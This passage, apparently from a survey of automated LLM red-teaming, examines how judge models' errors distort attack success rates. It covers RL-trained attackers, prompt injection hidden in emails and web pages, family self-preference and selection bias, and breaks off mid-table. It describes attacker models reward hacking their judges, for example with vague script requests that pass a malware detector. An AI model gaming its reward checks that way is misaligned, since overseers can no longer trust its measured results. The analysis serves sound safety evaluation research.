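The study presents this as evidence of systematic failures that different judges share, but a simpler shared error, a bias toward answering "harmful", would produce similar numbers. Four judges that ignored the responses and independently said "harmful" 80% of the time would each be right half the time on a balanced test. But when three of them were wrong together, the response would almost certainly be harmless, and the fourth would probably call it harmful too. Its accuracy on those responses would be 21%. On responses where exactly one of the other three was right, its accuracy would be 32%, compared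 with 34% to 45% for the study's four judges.

So the result doesn't require the judges to misclassify the same specific kinds of response. It could come from a shared tendency to label responses harmful, which wouldn't be surprising in a set where StrongREJECT had flagged every response. Either explanation would have a similar effect on a panel's count of successes, because a majority vote doesn't remove an error that most of the judges make. Stricter thresholds could reduce a general tendency to label responses harmful, but they would do little about specific kinds of response that every judge misclassifies.

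The paper's remedy is ReliableBench, which keeps the 41 goals on which the judges did best. Average accuracy on these goals is 70%. For all the goals, it is 57% according to the text and 53% according to a caption. The 41 goals were selected by accuracy on these same labels, so the judges may do somewhat worse on new responses. Dropping the other 59 goals also changes what the ASR measures. The paper gives subtle propaganda as an example of harm that is hard to judge, and a benchmark of easily judged goals is likely to contain less of it.

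### Choosing with one scorer and judging with another

Another way to weaken the link is to use one model to select the response and a second to score it, as in the 2023 attack by Huang and colleagues described earlier. The attack leaves the harmful request unchanged and samples 8 responses at each of 49 settings, which vary how randomly the target chooses its words. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% on Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues object that the comparison was far from equal, because GCG had only one response per goal while the other attack had 392.

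Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with the same 100 requests, taking 49 responses at each setting. On the 13B model, the judge accepted a single response about 20% of the time at most settings. The researchers then calculated a best-of-49 rate in two ways. In the first, the judge evaluated all 49 responses, and a request counted as a success if the judge accepted any of them. In the second, the scorer chose one response and the judge evaluated only that one. The second rate was only modestly lower.

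The success rate based on the scorer's choice couldn't have been higher than the rate under the first method. Whenever the judge accepts that choice, it has accepted at least one of the 49 responses, so the goal counts under both methods. Only the size of the gap is informative. A small gap could arise because the scorer and judge are both accurate or make the same mistakes, but also because the judge accepts so many of the 49 responses that almost any choice would pass.

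A made-up case shows how shared mistakes can keep the gap small. Suppose 50 of 100 goals have a real success among their 49 responses, and another 30 have no real success but each have two responses that the judge wrongly accepts. If the judge chooses the responses, the ASR is 80%. An accurate scorer whose errors are unrelated to the judge's would find the 50 real successes but would pick a wrongly accepted response for only about one of the other 30 goals, which gives an ASR of 51%. A scorer that makes the same mistakes as the judge would pick those responses nearly every time, and the ASR would stay close to 80%. A tester who saw only a small gap might conclude that the judge's errors hardly mattered, even though the scorer had reproduced them.

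Shared mistakes are quite likely in this experiment because the scorer and the judge learned in the same way from the same kind of data. Training them on different examples helps with mistakes caused by an odd example in only one training set, but not with mistakes caused by a pattern that runs through the whole source. If harmful answers in that source tend to be long and confident, both models can learn to treat length and confidence as signs of harm.

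Huang and colleagues found that their judge wrongly accepted some responses that consisted entirely of a marker for an unknown word or for the end of the text, and they had to filter these out. A scorer trained in the same way might have rated them highly too. The published comparison has no human labels to show whether the judge and scorer shared such errors. Chouldechova and colleagues weren't looking for shared errors, and used the result only to justify a simplification in their argument about unequal numbers of attempts.

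### Is a coupled success rate an upper bound?

Steering an attack by the judge that scores it can inflate the ASR, so the figure may seem like a ceiling. Shen and colleagues treat it as one for AMT-X, in which the same jury steers the attacker and decides whether it succeeded. They describe the ASR as what an attacker who can see the grading rubric could attain, and therefore as "an upper bound relative to a blind adversary" who sees only the target's replies. The reasoning is that an attacker who aims for the jury's approval should win it more often than one who doesn't.

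That is plausible for the number of successes the jury would count. But a reader mostly wants to know how often a blind attacker would really succeed, and the bound can fail there because of the jury's misses. In the notation of the error formula, it holds only if:

TPR·α(steered) + FPR·(1 − α(steered)) ≥ α(blind)

Suppose a blind attacker truly succeeds on 50% of goals and steering raises this to 60%. If the judge has a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.02, the steered attack's reported success rate will be about 43%. This supposed ceiling is lower than the blind attacker's true success rate.

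The jury's misses can also mislead the attacker, so that steering lowers α itself. After its opening stages, AMT-X drops a technique for the rest of a conversation if the response scores near zero and doesn't meet the current stage's aim. It also deletes the exchange from the conversation that the target sees. This saves effort when the jury is right, but if the jury has missed a harmful response, the attacker abandons a technique that was working. Shen and colleagues also have the attacker favour techniques with a good record, so a missed success can make a technique less likely to be chosen again.

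In the bakery example, the chatbot hides the recipe's quantities in a story about the baker's grandmother. The judge scores the story very low, so the steered attacker discards it. A blind attacker who reads the story may notice the weight of the flour and ask the chatbot to list everything else the grandmother put in the bowl. The chatbot then writes out the full recipe and the judge gives it a 10, so the blind attacker does better even by the judge's scores.

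Judges do miss harm for reasons this superficial. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) tested commonly used safety judges and found that changing the style of the output could raise the rate of missed harm by up to 0.24. An attacker guided by such a judge would learn to avoid the styles in which the judge misses harm.

The bound probably holds for AMT-X itself, though largely for a different reason from the one its designers give. In a pilot test on 34 human-labeled responses, the jury missed 1 of 20 harmful responses and wrongly flagged 5 of 14 harmless ones (about 36%), so its figures are much more likely to be too high than too low. The pilot was small, so the true miss rate could be as high as 25%, and it provides no evidence about responses produced by a search that the jury steers. Shen and colleagues treat the pilot only as a sanity check.

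The bound is also not very informative here, because AMT-X's more lenient ASR was between 97.6% and 100%, and an upper bound that high rules out almost no values.

A real attacker may also get feedback on whether an attack worked. Someone trying to steal the bakery's recipe never sees the jury's scores, but can bake the biscuits and taste them. This is slower than asking a judge, but it will catch both the invented recipe that the judge accepted and the real one that it missed.

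## What happens when the attacker is trained on the judge's scores?

In PAIR, the judge's scores are only text in the attacker's conversation, so they have no effect once the attacker starts a new one. Reinforcement learning uses the scores to change the attacker's weights, so the score for one goal affects the prompts the attacker writes for every later goal.

### Generate, query, score, update

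*Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* describes a typical loop, which trains an attacker to get past the guardrails on a financial company's AI systems. Each of its 50 rounds has four steps:

1. The attacker writes 12 prompts for each of 4 goals.
2. The target answers all 48 prompts.
3. A judge's score gives each prompt a reward r, from 0 for a clear failure to 1 for a complete success.
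4. The training program makes prompts that beat the average for their goal more likely, and the others less likely.

The size of each change depends on the prompt's "advantage":

A = (r − μ) / (σ + 0.1)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 12 rewards for that goal. This is a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which trained most of the attackers in this section.

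Training reinforces a success most strongly when it is rare. If one of twelve prompts earns a 1 and the rest earn 0, the successful prompt's advantage is about 2.4. If six succeed, each has an advantage of only 0.83. This makes sense when the judge is right, because a rare success carries more information. But the rare successes that training reinforces most are also the most likely to be false positives.

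### How a scoring error becomes a habit

Suppose the attacker uses two kinds of prompt against the bakery's chatbot. The first kind gets the real recipe 2% of the time. The second kind never gets it, but 10% of the time it leads the chatbot to invent a recipe that the judge accepts. At first, 95% of the attacker's prompts are of the first kind, so the judge accepts 2.4% of all responses, and 79% of those contain the real recipe.

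Writing more prompts in the same proportions wouldn't change that 79%, but training changes the proportions. The second kind of prompt earns five times as much reward on average, so the attacker uses it more and more. If it ends up using nothing else, the judge will accept 10% of responses, four times the original rate, but none of those will be real successes.

Training can also teach the attacker to avoid the kinds of attack whose successes the judge misses. If the judge scores the story about the baker's grandmother below the other attempts to get that secret, the attacker becomes less likely to ask for stories when trying to get any secret.

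The attacker can learn to exploit a judge's errors only if they are repeatable. Random errors don't favor any kind of prompt, so they slow the attacker's learning without biasing it. Many training loops also penalize the attacker for moving too far from the original model, which slows it in learning both to find real attacks and to exploit the judge's errors.

Some flaws are easy to foresee. In one task in *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming*, the attacker has to get a given piece of personal data past a detector. The easiest way to avoid detection is to leave the data out, so the loop gives credit only if the data is there.

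Other flaws are harder to prevent. The same paper reports 274 cases in which the judge, Claude Opus 4.8, wrongly marked an attack as successful when the target had misbehaved, but not in the way the goal required. The paper illustrates this mistake with a made-up example in which the target answers a request for a chocolate cake recipe with someone's email address and phone number.

These cases were picked out because the judge's written reasons looked suspicious, and one author then confirmed all 274. The cases therefore show that such errors occur but not how common they are. The paper also warns that a judge's error isn't necessarily evidence that the attacker learned to exploit it. Showing that would require evidence that the error rate rose from early rounds to late ones, which the paper didn't measure.

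### From one classifier to a rubric for every goal

The basic method dates from 2022, when Perez and colleagues trained an attacker with reinforcement learning, using a toxicity classifier's score for the target's answers as the reward. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) says that such training makes the attacker overfit to the reward and repeat nearly identical attacks.

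Beutel and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, instead had a language model generate many different goals, each with its own yes/no question for the judge. If the goal is to make the target recommend daily exercise, for example, the question is whether the answer urges daily exercise. For unsafe content, they averaged the judge's answer with a score from OpenAI's general moderation model:

reward = ½ · (probability that the judge answers "yes") + ½ · (moderation score)

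An attack that fools only one of the two scorers still earns about half the maximum reward, which weakens the incentive to exploit either scorer's flaws but doesn't remove it.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) multiplies the scores for several criteria instead of averaging them. With scores of 1 and 0, the average is 0.5 but the product is 0. Multiplying reduces the reward for exploiting a flaw in one criterion, but a real success also gets 0 if one criterion is wrongly scored 0. The criteria aren't independent either, because GPT-4.1 scores them all. GPT-4.1 is also the target when only the attacker is being trained, although the reported ASR comes from HarmBench's classifier.

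Bullwinkel and colleagues also had to add checks that don't rely on the judge. In long conversations, their attackers often started answering the harmful request themselves instead of getting the target to do it. A program now looks for signs of this and, if it finds any, sets the prompt-quality score to zero. *Align to Misalign* (2026) adjusts the judge's scoring template along with the attack prompts during the search.

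### 85% under one judge, 29% under another

In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA used generated rubrics to train an attacker for goals that ordinary safety classifiers may not cover. The large model Qwen3-235B wrote specific examples of each goal, ways to disguise a request, and a rubric of five yes/no questions. The attacker was Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model from the same family, and it trained on 15 goals, most of them kinds of offensive content such as insults and slurs.

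During training, either Qwen3-8B or the target applied the rubrics. The attacker's reward was 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and, in the best version, −0.2 for output too badly formatted to contain a usable attack. Qwen3-235B then applied its own rubrics to choose the best trained version and measure that version's success on 1,000 test prompts for the same 15 goals.

For new goals, such as generating malware or code that imports nonexistent software packages, the researchers used detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. These detectors are programs that mostly search the text for fixed patterns. The table gives the average ASR before and after training. The "before" figures are for the untrained Qwen3-8B, given the same kind of instructions.

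| | Qwen3-235B with its own rubrics | garak detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Training goals | 33.89% → 85% | not reported |
| New goals | not reported | 20.87% → 29.35% |

The gain is 51 points in one case and 8 in the other. Both the goals and the judge changed between the two cases, so either could explain the difference. The judge may have contributed because Qwen3-235B wrote the material for the attacks and also decided whether they worked. Separating the two effects would require results for the two empty cells.

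The second gain might also be small because the attacker learned skills that suit only the training goals. Three passes through the training data gave the best results on those goals, but success on some new goals peaked earlier. Another reason might be that some new goals scored 0% before and after training, because the generated instructions had drifted from what the detector was checking for.

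The detectors also made mistakes. Many of the malware attempts they marked as failures did contain code, but in a form the patterns didn't match. By the error formula, a detector with a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.1 would measure a real gain of 20 points as 8.

Choosing a version by Qwen3-235B's verdicts may also have meant passing over a stronger one. The chosen version, which had trained against Gemma-3-12b, reached 29.35% on the new goals, while a version that had trained against Qwen3-8B reached 37.8%.

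### Was the attacker exploiting its judge?

Padmakumar and colleagues found no significant examples of reward hacking in the attacker trained on 15 goals. They suggest that the detailed instructions and varied rubrics prevented it. This is plausible, because a trick that satisfies one rubric receives little reward if it fails the others.

Reward hacking was more common in earlier experiments, where the attacker trained on a single goal and one garak detector supplied the reward. The malware detector only checked whether the response contained code, since a program can't reliably tell malware from legitimate software. The attacker learned to make a vague request for a script. The target often responded with some code, and the detector counted it as malware.

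That comparison also changed two things at once, the number of goals (from one to 15) and the scoring method (from a detector to rubrics). Reward hacking is also easier to spot with a simple detector, because anyone who reads a vague request for a script can see that it isn't a real attack. If the attacker had learned to produce answers that merely sound harmful to a language model, a person reading a few samples might have been fooled too.

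The attacker usually did better when the target served as the training judge than when Qwen3-8B did, and the best version used Gemma-3-12b as both target and judge. This seems to favour closer coupling, but the two setups were identical when Qwen3-8B was the target, so the comparison depends on Gemma-3-12b and Mixtral-8x22B. Both are larger than Qwen3-8B and may simply have been better judges.

*Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that training on one judge's scores can produce real skill. The researchers trained an attacker on the verdicts of HarmAug-Guard, a small safety classifier, then tested it on 200 new goals against 12 new targets, with GPT-4o as the judge. The average attack success rate rose from about 37% before reinforcement learning to 81.5% after it.

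This gain of 44.5 points held up when the goals, targets and judge changed. HarmAug-Guard wrongly flagged 27% of harmless requests in one benchmark, but its mistakes may have been too scattered for the attacker to exploit. The new goals were also fairly similar to the training goals, which could explain why the gain carried over better than in the NVIDIA study.

GPT-4o's mistakes could still account for part of the gain. If the true success rate had stayed at 37%, GPT-4o would have had to misclassify about 70% of failed conversations as successes. A much lower error rate per response could produce this, because each conversation had up to five turns and one false positive was enough. If errors are independent, a false positive rate of 22% per response would produce the 70% over five turns.

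Three of the authors rated 132 responses, and their ratings agreed well with GPT-4o's, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level). This makes it unlikely that the whole gain is false. But they don't report GPT-4o's false positive rate before and after training, so a smaller bias remains possible.

### How GPT-Red decides what counts as a success

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe the training of OpenAI's model of the same name as the largest documented safety training run. The model mainly learns prompt injection, which means writing text that makes an AI system ignore its proper instructions. The text may come from the user or be hidden in something the system reads, such as an email or web page. GPT-Red trains alongside several defenders, which are rewarded for resisting it and finishing their original tasks.

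Its training uses different tests of success for different attacks. When a user's message tries to break a rule such as "never reveal this PIN", a program usually checks whether the rule was broken. An attack hidden in an email or web page must achieve its goal and also be feasible for a real attacker. Programs and language models check the second condition, and an attack that fails it gets no reward.

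For jailbreaks, a rubric measures how close the answer comes to the most harmful one possible. Two filters block easy ways to raise that score. One rejects prompts that already contain the harmful material and only ask the target to translate or rework it. The other rejects prompts that don't resemble a plausible user's conversation.

The attackers exploited flaws even in the programmatic checks. In one example, the rule banned Unicode emojis, symbols and pictograms. The attacker asked for an answer in Chinese, and the program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly use ambiguities like this.

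They also included a collection of such attacks in their tests of a later model, GPT-5.6. A flaw in the attacker's reward can therefore affect the defender's score. A model could improve its score on this example by refusing to write Chinese, without becoming any safer.

In a held-out test based on a public prompt injection contest, GPT-Red succeeded more often than the human contestants. Wallace and colleagues don't say what graded these attacks. In another test, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It achieved all three of its objectives, including getting the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. A judge would have little room to misread whether the price had changed, but this test covered only one system.

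GPT-Red's ASR against GPT-5.6 was below 4% in the contest scenarios. However, GPT-5.6 had been trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so it may be less resistant to an attacker that uses different methods. The contestants' original attacks also failed against GPT-5.6, apart from one recorded success that was a grading mistake, but the contestants wrote them in 2025, before GPT-5.6 existed.

### Where the attacks become less varied

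Attackers trained this way tend to settle on a few kinds of attack. Wallace and colleagues often saw this when they trained against a single defender, and used several defenders partly to prevent it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that GRPO reduced the variety of attacks and that two techniques meant to prevent this didn't solve the problem.

Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for the point in the loop where attacks start to become less diverse. In each of 24 iterations, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 goals. HarmBench's classifier judged the responses, and its yes/no verdict was the only reward. Tava compared three versions of the loop: one in which the defender also trained, one in which it stayed fixed, and one in which it trained but the attacker had half the usual learning rate.

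The study measures variety by turning each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averaging the distances between attacks on the same goal. It divides this average by the untrained attacker's average, so a score of 1 means no loss of variety.

| | After 12 iterations | After 24 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Defender trains | 0.891 | 0.552 |
| Defender fixed | 0.496 | 0.519 |
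| Defender trains, attacker at half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 |

The attacks narrowed even when the defender never changed, so the defender's adaptation can't be the main cause. Training the defender seems to have delayed the narrowing by about six iterations. That estimate is uncertain because Tava ran each version only once, and two runs with identical settings diverged by the second iteration.

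According to Tava, the attacks start to become less varied between the judge's verdict and the attacker's next set of prompts. From the first iteration, the attacks that the judge accepted were more alike than the full set of attacks. The reward then made the accepted kind more common and didn't favour variety. Attacks that most resembled a previous success were also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. The study didn't directly test whether the reward caused the loss of variety, which would require changing the reward.

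It is also unclear why some kinds of attack did better. They may have exploited a real weakness in the defender, or the judge may have been more lenient towards the responses they produced. In the last six iterations of the version where the defender trained, the judge accepted 62% of attacks with the most common opening and 52% of the others.

Suppose both groups really succeeded 40% of the time and the judge's true positive rate was 90%. False positive rates of 43% for the common opening and 27% for the rest would then produce the whole difference. Those rates are high, but Tava had no human labels or second judge to rule them out.

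By then, 83% to 88% of that attacker's valid prompts began with the same four words. If the judge misclassifies the responses to such prompts, most of its verdicts could be wrong for the same reason, and running more of these attacks won't average out the error.

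## Does it matter if attacker and judge come from the same model family?

Using an attacker and judge from the same model family, like the Qwen3 models in NVIDIA's pipeline, could distort an attack success rate (ASR) even if the attacker never received a score. The judge might show self-preference, scoring text from itself or related models differently than other text. The two models might also make the same mistakes because they were trained on much the same data.

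Most research on self-preference tests judges on text written by the judge or a related model. In red teaming, the judge mainly grades the target's response, so the attacker's writing matters only if the judge also reads the prompt or the target repeats part of it. A Claude judge has very little Claude text to favour when Claude attacks Llama, but when GPT attacks Claude, nearly everything the judge grades was written by Claude. Self-preference therefore depends mostly on whether the judge and target are related, though any of the three models can share mistakes with another.

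### How strongly do judges favour their relatives?

A judge may prefer answers from its own model family simply because they are better, which makes self-preference hard to measure. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separated self-preference from answer quality using four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared answers from every pair of families in both orders, and no model judged its own answers.

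When the same answers were shown to different judges, all four model families did better with the judge from their own family, by 6.7 percentage points on average. Yi's answers, for example, got 49.7% of the Yi judge's votes (a tie counts as half) but only 42.1% of the other judges' votes. Checking whether a judge prefers its own family's answers to everyone else's is a worse test, because the result mostly reflected how good the answers were. On that test Qwen, whose answers were the strongest in the set, looked heavily biased, with a preference of 16 points, while Yi, whose answers were the weakest, looked unbiased.

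Familiarity may explain much of this family effect. The judges gave each token (a word or part of a word) about twice the probability when a model from their own family had written the text, and controlling for this difference reduced the estimated effect by 61%. Hiding the models' names may not help much. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tested judges on medical answers, found that hiding names removed only about 8% of the judges' preference for their own answers.

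A jailbreak judge usually gives each response a yes or no, without comparing it to another. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this format with criteria that a program can check, such as whether an answer contains commas. They divided the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failed answers by the rate for failed answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

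On a test of following instructions, 11 of 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were below 1.2, and the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two judges. GPT-5's ratio on coding problems was 20, but 97% of its verdicts there were correct, so even a ratio that large can come from few mistakes. Pombal and colleagues also found much less self-preference in yes/no grading than in direct comparisons, so the 6.7-point figure given earlier may be too high for jailbreak judges.

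Some criteria in their medical test describe faults that lower an answer's score, and self-preference was stronger on these. A jailbreak rubric also describes faults, since a response meets it by being harmful, so a judge that favours targets from its own family would tend to lower the ASR. However, *Play Favorites* (2025) found that Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, while GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored theirs too high.

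Safety tests provide less evidence. *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, checked whether judges reported fewer unsafe responses from models in their own family than from other models, and found no strong pattern. This check resembles the test that made Yi look unbiased. If models from a judge's own family are less safe than others, the judge could be lenient towards them and still report more unsafe responses from them.

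### Judges and the models they helped train

A judge can also favour another company's model if that model learned from the judge's output. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Preference Leakage*, using a generator that writes training answers, a student model that learns from them, and a judge that scores the student. The judge and generator may be the same model, one may descend from the other through training, or both may belong to the same family.

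In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B (the "teachers") each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained separate copies of a base model (the "students") on each teacher's answers, then had the three teachers judge the students against one another. For a pair of students, the "preference leakage score" measures how much more often each wins when its own teacher judges than on average under both their teachers. If each wins 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other's, the average is 50% and the score is (62 − 50)/50, or 24%.

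The table gives the scores for copies of Mistral-7B, with generators and judges from the GPT and Gemini families except where noted.

| Link between judge and generator | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Generator is a Mistral model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

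Belonging to the same model family therefore matters much less than having a direct training link. The effect also vanished when GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students, with scores of −0.1% and 1.7% for the two base models tested. Since the score only compares the two judges, this could mean that neither favoured its own student, or that both reward the same kind of answer.

The judges did no better than chance at recognising their own students' answers, although a small trained classifier could tell three students apart 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for GPT and Gemini from 17.5% to 9%. A judge can apparently favour a style without recognising its source.

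In red teaming, the target corresponds to the student, as when GPT-4 judges Vicuna, which was trained partly on conversations with GPT-4. The attacker doesn't correspond to the generator, because its prompts aren't normally used to train the target.

The analogy is also loose because these judges chose the better of two ordinary answers, a task in which style matters a lot. The effect was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. In jailbreak scoring, it is probably also small when the judge checks whether the target revealed a particular password, and larger when the judge rates how convincing a harmful answer is.

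### Do related models make the same mistakes?

Suppose the bakery's chatbot invents a recipe, and the judge learned about baking from the same websites as the chatbot. The judge may accept the recipe as real because it would have made the same guess. This can happen even if the judge doesn't favor the writing style of its own model family. It matters only if an attack must extract the real recipe to succeed.

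Related models share more mistakes than unrelated ones, but unrelated models also share many. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Across 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. This agreement rate was only 2.2 percentage points higher when both models came from the same company, and 5.5 points higher when either model was one standard deviation more accurate.

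In a larger set of 349 models, the average rate of agreement on wrong answers was 42%. It was 6.6 points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. Models from different companies can also share errors. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer 99.9% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

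Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether such similarity affects judging. They measured how far two models agree beyond what their accuracy alone would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Nine judges then marked free-text answers without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

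Goel and colleagues studied 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These correlations come from exam questions, and neither study tested judgments of harm. If the pattern carries over, replacing a Claude judge with a GPT judge would remove the family link but leave most of the shared mistakes. A panel of judges from several families would be limited for the same reason.

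### Claude Haiku as attacker, target and judge

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the attacker, target and original judge in the 178 attempts that GPT-5.4 re-scored for *AgentRedBench*. The attacks were prompt injections hidden in business data such as emails and documents. The table counts both full and partial successes as harm.

| | GPT-5.4: harm | GPT-5.4: no harm |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku: harm | 89 | 3 |
| Haiku: no harm | 11 | 75 |

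The judges agreed on 92.1% of attempts (Cohen's kappa = 0.842). In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 found harm and Haiku did not. Overall, Haiku found harm in 52% of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 56%, so this sample provides no evidence that Haiku inflated the ASR. If the two judges were equally strict, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time.

*AgentRedBench* describes this as the opposite of self-preference, which is true if self-preference means giving Haiku's attacks too much credit. But Haiku was also the target, and a judge lenient towards its own behaviour would overlook harm in the same way. Or Haiku may be stricter than GPT-5.4 about what counts as an attack, whatever the target. Both judges would have to score other targets as well to distinguish these explanations.

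GPT-5.4 rated all 11 of those attempts as partial successes. The difference is slightly reversed for full successes, with 65 for Haiku and 62 for GPT-5.4. These verdicts required little subjective judgment because each scenario's criteria name an exact web address, code or recipient. A test with a vaguer rubric might show a larger family effect.

The re-scoring also covers single attempts, while the ASR counts scenarios. When Haiku missed a success, the attacker could try again, and the scenario would still count as a success if Haiku caught a later one. The comparison cannot reveal mistakes that Haiku and GPT-5.4 share.

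### 32 pairs of judge and attacker

*VirtualCrime* (Tang, Wang et al., 2026) tested more attacker-judge pairs, but its attacker plays a criminal in a text simulation, with tasks such as robbing a vault or starting a prison riot. It doesn't write prompts to break another model. The judge reads each action the attacker proposes and estimates how likely it is to work, given the guards, locks and other obstacles. Because the judge grades the attacker's own text, the simulation tests self-preference quite directly, but in judgments of feasibility rather than harm.

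Four judges scored the same 374 actions by eight attackers. To allow for some judges being more generous than others, Tang and colleagues calculated a deviation for each pair:

deviation = (judge's score for this attacker − judge's average score) − (the same difference, averaged over the other three judges)

Only one model, ByteDance's Doubao-1.6, served as both attacker and judge. As judge, it scored its own actions 3.3 points above its average for all eight attackers. The other three judges scored its actions 4.9, 3.1 and 4.2 points above their own averages, a mean of 4.1. The deviation is therefore −0.8 points, which means Doubao-1.6 scored itself slightly lower, relative to its average, than the other judges did.

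In four more pairs, the judge and attacker were different models from the same provider. Their deviations were +4.6, −1.0, −1.6 and −2.1 points. These four figures and the earlier one all lie within the range of the other 27 pairs, from −6.5 to +5.1. Tang and colleagues conclude that there was no self-preference.

That range is too wide to rule out a real preference of 5 points. The +4.6 comes from Gemini 3 Flash judging Gemini 2.5 Pro and is the second highest of all 32 deviations. It may reflect a family preference, but it could also be ordinary disagreement, since another Doubao judge deviated by almost as much in favour of GPT-5.

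The average of the five, −0.2 points, is more informative. Its rough 95% interval is −3.6 to +3.2 if the pairs are independent. This counts against a general preference of much more than 3 points in this simulation, but a single family could still have a larger preference.

The measure can also understate a preference. Two of the four judges were Doubao models, and each was among the judges the other was compared against. If both had overrated Doubao-1.6 by 6 points, its deviation under each would have been only 3.5 points.

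Tang and colleagues have a more precise result. Doubao-1.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated the sophistication of the criminal behaviour in all 960 runs on a five-level scale. After adjusting for how the two models rated other models' runs, neither rated its own runs higher than the other did. The 95% intervals exclude a bias of more than a tenth of a level towards a model's own runs.

### An experiment that could isolate a family effect

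None of these tests varies attacker, target and judge separately. Even in CART's 49 pairings of attacker and judge, each judge steered its own run, so the judges scored different responses. A fully crossed experiment would avoid this:

1. Choose several model families, with at least two models from each, to separate the effect of using the same model from that of using a relative.
2. Have every attacker attack every target on the same goals, with a fixed number of attempts and no scores. The goals shouldn't come from trials on one of the models, as *AgentRedBench*'s scenarios did with Haiku.
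3. Have every judge score every stored response, using the same rubric and without seeing model names.
4. Have people label a random sample of responses for each attacker and target, including some that every judge called failures.

The analysis also has to allow for how generous each judge is. Awuni and colleagues could skip this because their judges had to divide each vote between two answers. A jailbreak judge can call every response a success. For two families A and B, the calculation is:

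family effect = (judge A − judge B, on target A) − (judge A − judge B, on target B)

Suppose judge A marks 30% of target A's responses as successful attacks and judge B marks 36%. For target B's responses, the rates are 40% and 41%, respectively. Judge A's rate minus judge B's is −6 points for target A and −1 point for target B. The family effect is therefore −6 − (−1) = −5 points, so the judges are relatively lenient towards their own families' behaviour. With only two families, the whole effect could come from one judge, and adding more families would show which.

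To test for a link between attacker and judge, the formula can be used with two attackers in place of the two targets. The human labels would show whether a difference comes from missed successes or false ones, and would expose mistakes that all the judges make. They could also reveal a blind spot shared by attacker A and judge A, where attackers from other families find successes that attacker A rarely finds and judge A misses.

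Such an experiment would need to be fairly large. Haiku and GPT-5.4 disagreed on about 8% of attempts. At that rate, measuring the family effect for two judges and two targets to within 2 points would take about 1,600 independent responses per target, nine times the number that GPT-5.4 re-scored. Repeated attempts at the same goal aren't independent, so the required number would be higher.

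## How much do the designers' own choices move the figure?

An attacker, target and judge from three unrelated model families can still be linked through the people who chose them. If a team sees results before settling the goals, judge, rubric and success threshold for its own attack or defence, its choices can move the figure in the team's favour even when everyone acts in good faith.

Suppose an attack's true success rate is 40%, and a team tests it on 50 goals with a perfect judge. Chance alone gives the measured rate a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points. If the team tries 20 equally good wordings of the attack, with independent results, and reports the best, the expected figure is about 53%. Each measurement is unbiased, so the extra 13 points come from reporting only the highest.

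Chouldechova and colleagues give a published example of this kind of selection. Yu and colleagues built many prompt templates with their attack, GPTFuzzer, and reported the success rate of the best one on the same requests used to build them. Choosing the template on one set of requests and testing it on another would remove the resulting inflation. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) adds that HarmBench standardises the goals and the judge but leaves open which variant of an attack the attack's developers submit.

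Most of the evidence shows only that designers' choices can move the figure. It is much harder to show that designers make those choices in their own favour.

### The same 596 responses under four judges

The judge's effect is clearest when only the judge changes. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) ran four judges on 596 responses from HarmBench's validation set, each labelled by three people. One judge was HarmBench's classifier, and the others were small general-purpose models with a short rubric. In the table, recall is the true positive rate, and the attack success rates (ASRs) are derived from each judge's precision, its recall and the number of real successes it found.

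| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
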